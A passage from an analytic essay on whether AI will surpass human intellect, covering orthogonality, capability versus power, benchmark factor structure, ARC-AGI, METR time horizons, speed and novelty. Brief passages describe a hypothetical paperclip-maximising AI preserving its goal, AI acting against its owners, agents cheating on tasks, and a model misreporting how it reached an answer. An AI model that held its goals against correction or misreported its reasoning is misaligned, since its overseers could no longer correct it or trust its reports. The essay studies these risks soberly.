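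Müller and Cannon argue that using the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout doesn't help. A Go program with purely instrumental intelligence can reason only about the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise that it could bribe its opponent, or that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. They ask why a program that could think of these things would never think that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Any line between the two kinds of thought looks arbitrary to them.

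Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the line isn't arbitrary. The program could consider all these thoughts, but intelligence also means not accepting false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", it is false that, other things being equal, keeping promises is always better. If "better" means something else, the program can accept the claim without having a reason to act on it.

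He treats reflection on goals in the same way. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips might consider whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would lead to, and that standard nearly always favours keeping its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changes its goal, and promises to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it does. The machine then changes its goal because doing so leaves more paperclips.

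Häggström admits that this reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. The assumption would fail if objective moral truths existed, every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to obey. He doubts that all three conditions hold. Even if they did, people might not be safe. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

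Häggström shows that the argument can work with a single sense of intelligence. Agents that search the web and run programs also already operate in a much wider world than a Go board. Müller and Cannon are right that humans reconsider their goals, but it is an open question whether machines would, and reconsidering a goal doesn't always improve it. A machine that thinks very differently from people might settle on a goal its makers never imagined, which would make it harder to predict. Müller and Cannon also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if it were badly designed or used.

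### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question a different step, the one from capability to power. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), divides the "slippery" concept of intelligence into these two parts. A system can be very capable without having any power over people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and human work to consist increasingly of controlling AI.

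In the conference lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) supports this with the history of electricity. Factories once ran on a single large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric generator and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line, with new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan expects AI to need decades of similar adaptation. Superintelligence would face other delays too. For example, a new medical treatment often requires trials that involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor conclude that AI cannot overcome such limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside it.

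*The mistake of conflating intelligence* similarly argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government he leads as legitimate, not because he is the smartest person on Earth. The essay adds that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. The correlation for nations is less reassuring, because a large group of cooperating AI copies might resemble a nation more than a person.

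Capability is different from power but can lead to it. Carlsmith's first premise concerns tasks that people already use to gain power, such as persuasion and strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, a machine could gain authority as people do, by persuading others. People can also hand over power voluntarily, for instance when a company lets AI make decisions because its competitors do. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view is as much a prescription as a prediction, so it depends partly on people choosing to keep control.

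They also think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disagrees, and argues that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. Electricity is a good guide to how slowly organisations change, but a poor guide to how easily people can control AI, because electricity doesn't make plans.

Narayanan now says that his and Kapoor's view holds unless there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, although he doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They want governments to invest in resilience, such as better defences for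 hospitals and power grids and stricter screening of synthetic biology orders. Their concession about attackers also seems to apply to an AI system that acts against its owners' wishes, which wouldn't have to wait for wider adoption either.

Narayanan's lecture offers evidence of how unlike people these systems still are. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading agents rose sharply, but their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and failing in ways people can repair, improved by only five or ten percentage points. Unpredictable failures give companies a good reason to keep AI away from important decisions, and this delay protects people. The failures become dangerous if companies let AI make those decisions anyway.

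### Who gains from the warnings?

O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the important question is whom the warnings serve. He notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology. In his view, these warnings present the builders as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need huge investment, little regulation and control over the decisions. The warnings also, he says, draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance. As evidence he cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which mentioned labour and discrimination but placed its strongest requirements on developers of very large models.

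Self-interest is a good reason to distrust what company leaders say about their own products, whether they call them dangerous or safe, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Turing and Good made the argument decades before anyone had such a product to sell, and its premises are no stronger or weaker now. The critique has no bearing on whether the differences between human and machine thinking make AI safer or more dangerous. The executive order also fits O'Sullivan's account badly in one respect, because its heaviest duties fell on the companies he says benefit from the warnings.

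His stronger argument is that politicians have limited attention and that present harms deserve more of it. The wording of a few policies isn't enough to establish how much attention one concern takes from the other. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy deny that anyone has to choose between the two concerns, and a legislature could pass laws on both workplace surveillance and the testing of large models in the same year.

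## How AI systems and people perform and fail on the same tests

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor these results share general intelligence. If AI abilities also rise together, a single number might measure how close machines are to human intellect. Researchers have looked for such a number by comparing language models with each other, and have also given models tests that people have taken.

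### Do AI abilities rise together?

Among people, scores on different mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. Factor analysis, a statistical method, looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce such a pattern. In people, it yields a general factor that accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the total variation in scores (the variance).

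Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied the method to language models. They took 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-copies, which left 591, and compared their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. So the models' abilities were more strongly correlated than people's are. None of the tests measured spatial ability, which probably made the factor look stronger than it is. But even verbal tests, which resemble one another, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

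*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one: comprehension, which accounted for 33 percent of the variance, text prediction (31 percent) and reasoning (17 percent). The sample was small and the statistical model fitted it poorly. Even so, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at text prediction, which is hard to reconcile with a single underlying ability.

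The number of factors seems to depend on the models and tests analysed. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 92 percent of the variance on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024. Among later models, many of them specialised in reasoning, it explained 64 percent. The later group had only four models, so the drop could be due to chance.

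A general factor in models may also reflect something other than intelligence. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Krakauer adds that models are not a natural population, because developers design each one to beat its predecessors. Newer models therefore tend to do better than older ones on all tests. Similarly, speed, quietness and safety would correlate strongly across a century of cars, although engineers had to work on each separately.

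In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI considers two explanations for why AI models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all of them, so a developer who improves that ability improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers raise them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI found one component that captured about half the variance in scores, plus a weak second one that it named after Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at agent tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. It counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

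In a deep world, training a model to write better code might also make it better at deception or strategy without anyone intending it. In a contingent world, somebody has to pay for each improvement, which gives people more warning and control, though companies have so far been willing to pay.

### Why a shared factor does not rank people and models together

Epoch AI also publishes an index that places models on one scale even if they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that

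$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

- C is the capability of the model.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α (alpha) measures how sharply the score rises as capability passes difficulty.
- σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. It gives 50 percent when C equals D.

To anchor the scale, Ho and colleagues set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, a test of choosing the right word to complete a sentence. They estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 2.65 for its 2025 successor, GPT-5. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 percent for GPT-4 and 93 percent for GPT-5. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and the same α, it predicts 26 percent and 50 percent. The shared scale lets researchers compare models released years apart, even after the older benchmarks have become too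 easy. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number captures capability cleanly, but they chose one for simplicity.

No point on this scale marks the human level, and adding one is hard because a factor summarises only how the members of one group differ from each other. Some invented scores show that it doesn't measure how that group compares with another.

| | Knowledge quiz | Visual puzzles |
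|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Person A | 20 | 80 |
| Person B | 30 | 88 |
| Person C | 40 | 96 |

Among the models, and separately among the people, the two scores are perfectly correlated and a single factor explains all the variance. But every model scores higher than every person on the quiz and lower on the puzzles, and the correlation across all six is negative. Real scores have shown this pattern too. Most people solve simple visual puzzles easily and barely beat guessing on doctoral-level science questions, while many models have done the opposite.

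### Profiles of ability

A profile that reports each ability separately, against a human standard, avoids this problem. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychology's best-tested model of human abilities, and makes each worth up to 10 points.

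| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The ten separate scores are more useful than the total. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new from one session to the next is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. A system with nine perfect scores and no long-term memory would get 90 percent. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero.

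Neither way of combining the scores is obviously right. People with severe amnesia cannot store new memories either, but they can reason and converse normally, and few people would call them unintelligent. They would still struggle to keep most jobs or carry out a plan that took months. The missing memory therefore matters more to what a system can do unaided over a long period than to whether it counts as AGI. Developers partly make up for it by giving models notes and searchable files.

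By this standard, GPT-5 was not AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) draws the same conclusion about the systems tested in 2025, because the definition requires a system to match people across the whole profile of abilities. It adds that the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so its profile is a poor guide to current models.

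Google DeepMind proposed its own profile in March 2026, announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026). Its ten abilities overlap with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, but include social cognition, attention and metacognition, which is knowledge of one's own thinking. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of people, then report where each system falls in the human range. A system might, for example, beat 80 percent of people at planning and 30 percent at reading a social situation. This puts people and machines on one scale for each ability, but a ranking among people can't show how far a machine is above the best of them. Several of the abilities don't have good tests yet, and Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones.

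### ARC-AGI and the human baseline

The best-known tests of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems are the ARC-AGI series, which the researcher François Chollet started. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the player gets a simple turn-based game without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that each person can solve all of them.

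In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7 percent. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9 percent and cost less to run. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model in July, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but OpenAI's model solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning.

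Astra scored higher with a better harness, but the same model did the reasoning both times. Human players don't have to forget their train of thought after each move, so the better harness arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, instead treats the higher score as less genuine. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, which is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

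*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026, and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the more generous harness. Each version of the test targets things that people still do better than machines, so the first results always favour people. The series is therefore useful for finding the remaining gaps, but it is a poor measure of how machines compare with people overall. Those gaps have been closing quickly, and a model approached a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 about six months after its release.

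### The same answers by different means

AI systems and people can get the same test score in very different ways. One difference is how much language they learn from. A child encounters perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments, roughly a hundred thousand times as much language.

Building a model's general abilities takes vastly more data than a child needs, but a finished model can sometimes learn a new task from very little. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people. This quick learning may matter more for competition with people than the amount of training data, since developers build each model's general abilities only once. The need for so much data is still a weakness in fields where little exists.

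Machines and people also make different mistakes. Classifiers, for example, mislabel adversarial images, which are pictures subtly altered to fool them. In a well-known case from 2014, the alteration changed a classifier's label for a photograph from panda, with 58 percent confidence, to gibbon, with 99 percent. In a 2018 experiment by researchers at Google, images altered to fool several classifiers also swayed people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second, though people recover when they have time to look.

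Adversarial images matter mainly for reliability and security. Someone who finds a picture or phrase that misleads one copy of a model can use it against every other copy, whereas a trick that fools one person may not fool another. A system can therefore outscore people on an ordinary test and still be easier to fool deliberately.

Interpretability researchers can partly trace how a model reaches an answer. In 2025 a team at Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal signals estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the team asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

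The model added the numbers correctly but gave a wrong explanation of how it did so. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately. People also misreport how they reach decisions, so this alone doesn't make the model less intelligent than a person. It does mean anyone supervising a model needs better evidence of its reasoning than its own account.

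### Is human-level intelligence already here?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes and consider most of these differences irrelevant. They argue that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and that the same evidence should count for machines. Johnson mentions one such piece of evidence, a Turing test at the same university in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual people.

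Chen and colleagues, quoted in a discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, also address learning efficiency, arguing that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed a single year. That is right about a skill somebody already has, but less convincing for general intelligence, which people value largely because it lets them cope with things they haven't practised. ARC Prize includes efficiency in its definition of AGI for this reason, so the two sides can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

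Vannacci (2026) calls the comparison a false symmetry in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*. He objects that Chen and colleagues treat minds and models as two black boxes and judge both by their outputs, even though engineers built the models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next word fragment. Since he thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour, he sees no need to add intelligence to the explanation. He would accept a claim of AGI only if a system did something that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

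No machine could be intelligent by this standard, because everything a machine does has some mechanism behind it. By the same reasoning, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists had explained the brain. "Predicting the next fragment" describes what a model produces, not how it computes it. Anthropic's researchers knew how their model was built, but they still had to study it to learn how it added two numbers.

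The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better case for asymmetry in the Daily Nous discussion. A large enough table of prepared replies could pass any typed test without being intelligent. When a person does well, we can infer intelligence more safely because we know that a human brain produced the answers, without help from a phone. Similarly, shoppers can identify fruit at a glance unless the shop is known to stock convincing fakes.

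Maudlin's point matters for what a test score predicts, whatever one thinks about intelligence. Someone who passes a medical exam can almost certainly also tell a patient's left arm from the right, so examiners don't need to test that. They know which abilities go together in people but cannot assume that the same ones go together in a model, so a model with the same score may lack an ability that nobody thought to test.

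A philosopher commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* pointed out that AI has far more data, memory and energy than any person, and suggested comparing the two on equal energy and space. Otherwise, he wrote, it is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. Equal conditions would make a fairer contest, but they don't matter to the worry that AI will surpass human intellect, because AI systems won't have to compete with people on the 20 watts a brain uses.

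### What a test score can show

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" and recommends the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, which also can't explain how they think. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out correct answers with his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, Hans failed. He had been watching for tiny movements that his questioners made when he reached the right number.

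Pfungst was able to test whether Hans the horse could count without a theory of horse minds, by changing something that should have made no difference if he could. Testers can do the same with models by rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, which a person who understood the problem would hardly notice. Kearns cites several studies in which such changes shifted models' scores drastically, which suggests that the models had relied partly on the wording.

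Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, has a similar effect. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of the questions of a certain kind but has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 questions on a benchmark. It gets those 30 right, plus 42 of the other 70, and scores 72 percent. A person who scores 70 percent on unseen questions would rank below the model despite being better at solving them. Kearns lists further faults, including wrong answer keys and companies that publish only their best results.

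These faults mostly inflate scores, but poor test conditions can also lower them, as the standard harness did for Astra. If the questions were new and secret and the result holds up when they are reworded, a high score establishes that the system could do that task with the tools it had. A low score shows only that the system failed under those conditions, and someone with a better setup may soon get it to succeed. Anyone who relies for safety on a system being unable to do something should therefore want to know how hard the testers tried to get it to succeed.

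## Speed: how much faster machines think and what that achieves

Speed is the advantage that people most readily credit to machines. It is easy to measure, but most benchmarks record whether an answer is right, not how long it took. Measurements of how much faster machines are than humans range from a factor of ten million to less than ten, depending on whether people time the components or the whole task.

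### Neurons and processors

A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 gigahertz, or two billion cycles a second. Bostrom pointed out this ten-million-fold gap, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy note in *Artificial Stupidity* (2020). If the speed of thought depended only on these rates, a machine could do a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

The comparison is misleading because the brain has no central clock and does far more things at once than a processor. According to Trazzi and Yampolskiy, the brain takes up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image. A neuron can fire at most 20 times in that time, so the brain must recognise a street or a face in a short series of steps, with huge numbers of neurons active in each. A processor that performed one operation per tick would perform two billion operations a second, whereas Bostrom's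 upper estimate for the brain is $10^{17}$, or 50 million times as many.

Comparing brains and machines by how many operations they perform is no fairer than comparing them by clock speed. Chips built for AI, like brains, perform many operations at once, and a machine might need far fewer operations than a brain to get the same result, since evolution may not have found the most efficient methods.

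### Ten bits per second

Another approach is to measure how quickly people produce behaviour. The biologists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits amount to picking one option out of 1,024. Their main example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

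$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{second}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}$$

English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter, so a character carries only about one bit. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only what changes the outcome, so hitting the same key harder adds nothing. By this measure, a language model that wrote 80 words a second would produce 400 bits per second, which is 40 times the typist's rate but far less than ten million times.

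The typist's fingers might be what holds the rate down, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Other activities give broadly similar rates:

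| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The figure of 10 is therefore accurate only to an order of magnitude. It is still tiny compared with what the senses take in, since the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Nobody has fully explained the difference, but part of the reason is that people pursue one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

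Bits per second don't measure how hard the bits were to find. A mathematician who spends 2,000 working hours on a proof of 5,000 characters produces less than a thousandth of a bit per second, while any cheap computer can store binary digits millions of times faster than the human champion can memorize them. Zheng and Meister go too far when they say machines will excel at every human task simply because computing power keeps doubling. Their argument about roads is better. Engineers designed roads for drivers who process 10 bits per second, and if they rebuilt them for much faster machines, people would be too slow and would have to keep off them.

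### Timing whole tasks

The organisation METR, which evaluates AI systems, compares people and machines on complete pieces of work, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task.
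2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve passes 50 percent is the agent's 50 percent time horizon.

The curve has the form

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, β (beta) measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's index. With h at 10 hours and β at 1, an agent would succeed on 73 percent of five-hour tasks and 27 percent of twenty-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would be 3.8 hours.

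The hours measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent works on it. METR does not publish agents' exact working times because they depend heavily on the setup, but it says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents write code faster, often get it right without repeated revision, and have less to look up. People who already know a project would be faster than METR's testers, who come to each task as a new employee would.

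Time horizons have grown quickly. GPT-5, from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and, for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

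METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

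The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. But if the human times were off by as much as individual testers' times vary, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

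An AI's speed is worth little if someone has to redo its work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks models can reliably complete are far shorter in real work than METR's chart implies. Extrapolating that chart, the best models of September 2026 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work, which would make that estimate about 12 minutes. When he compares the same models, the gap shrinks to a factor of 33. The extrapolation isn't a METR measurement, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are. But METR also finds that agents do worse on messy tasks, and in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met Epoch AI's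 standard for its employees on real tasks from its own office.

### Fifty calculations in physics

Machines do best on difficult work that has a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI, but experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. One problem is to find a quantity called the Page time in a model of a black hole. A physicist who had worked on the original calculation needed about a day to adapt it, and the paper estimates that other experts would have needed several days.

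OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone but able to search the web and run programs, got 49 of the 50 right. The whole set cost $116, or about $2.33 per problem. If an expert is paid $400 a day and takes a full day to reach a correct answer, that answer costs about 170 times as much. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions. Without web search, Astra still solved 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature.

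Each agent went through the set only once, so its score could easily vary by a problem or two. Some of the experts had used AI to work out their solutions, so some of the answers may have been seen before. The test is better evidence about accuracy and cost than about speed, because most problems had a limit of eight hours, about a working day. But one system covered all 50 problems, and no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. A person outside the relevant specialty would first need weeks or months to learn it, and Astra doesn't need that time.

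Chandra and colleagues chose problems that known techniques could solve. In research, a calculation like this comes after someone has found a question worth asking and put it in a form that can be answered. In the team's experience, agents are poor at moving to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first turns out to be too hard, so physicists still have to do that part at human speed.

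### Does AI speed up the people who use it?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. The AI wrote code quickly, but the developers lost time instructing it, waiting for it and correcting its code. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them faster.

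That result came from tools that are long out of date. METR's follow-up with later tools suggested a speed-up, but some developers avoided tasks they might have to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work AI helps with most.

A newer design avoids this problem by giving every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast, needing about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task. It measured the gain from one model to the next, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

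### Waiting for the world

The speed of a whole project depends on how much of it a machine can speed up. If a fraction f of the work runs s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

The earlier example was a 100-day project with 90 days of thinking and 10 of waiting for an experiment. If a machine does the thinking 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster overall. The table gives the overall gain for other cases, including the factor of ten million from the comparison of neurons and processors.

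| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a project is 90 percent thinking and 10 percent waiting, speeding up the thinking ten million times instead of 100 times barely helps, because nearly all the remaining time is waiting. Reducing the waiting would help much more, and a faster thinker may be able to do that by replacing some experiments with simulations or running them side by side. The share of time spent waiting is close to zero for a proof that a computer can check, and very large for a drug that doctors must test on patients for years.

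AI research itself lies in between. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The formula gives a doubling if AI does half of the work instantly, though many other combinations would fit. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because the published version leaves out much of the evidence.

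### Would speed alone be enough?

Existing systems are fast, but unlike Bostrom's speed superintelligence, they cannot do everything a human mind can, and speed makes up for only part of the difference. A machine that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has a 90 percent chance of solving it at least once in 22 independent attempts. The extra attempts are valuable if a proof checker can pick out the correct one, but they achieve little if nobody can tell which answer is right.

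Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the attempt quickly would help only with the mixed third. Machines can also use their speed to reason for longer before answering. This often improves the answer, but longer reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

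Speed alone would therefore not amount to surpassing human intellect. It isn't strictly necessary either. Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that a machine slowed to a human pace could still find better ideas than any person. But if machines matched the quality of good human experts' work across most fields, even a modest speed advantage would put them ahead on nearly all work with a deadline.

Speed also makes machines harder to supervise. A person reads about 250 words a minute, while a model that writes 80 words a second produces 4,800 words a minute. About nineteen people would have to read without a break to keep up with one copy of the model, and they would have no time to think about what they had read.

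## Novelty: whether AI produces new ideas or recombines old ones

A machine could answer every question faster than people and still depend on them for new ideas. Ada Lovelace raised this objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

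Turing gave two answers to Lovelace's objection in 1950. The first was that machines often surprised him. A critic might say the surprise was his own doing, but he replied that the same is true when a person or a book surprises us. The second was that people may not pass Lovelace's test either, since someone's original work may have grown out of what a teacher taught them. The second answer is better, because a faulty thermostat can also surprise its owner. Lovelace's description also no longer fits the technology, since nobody could have written down the instructions by which a trained network plays Go.

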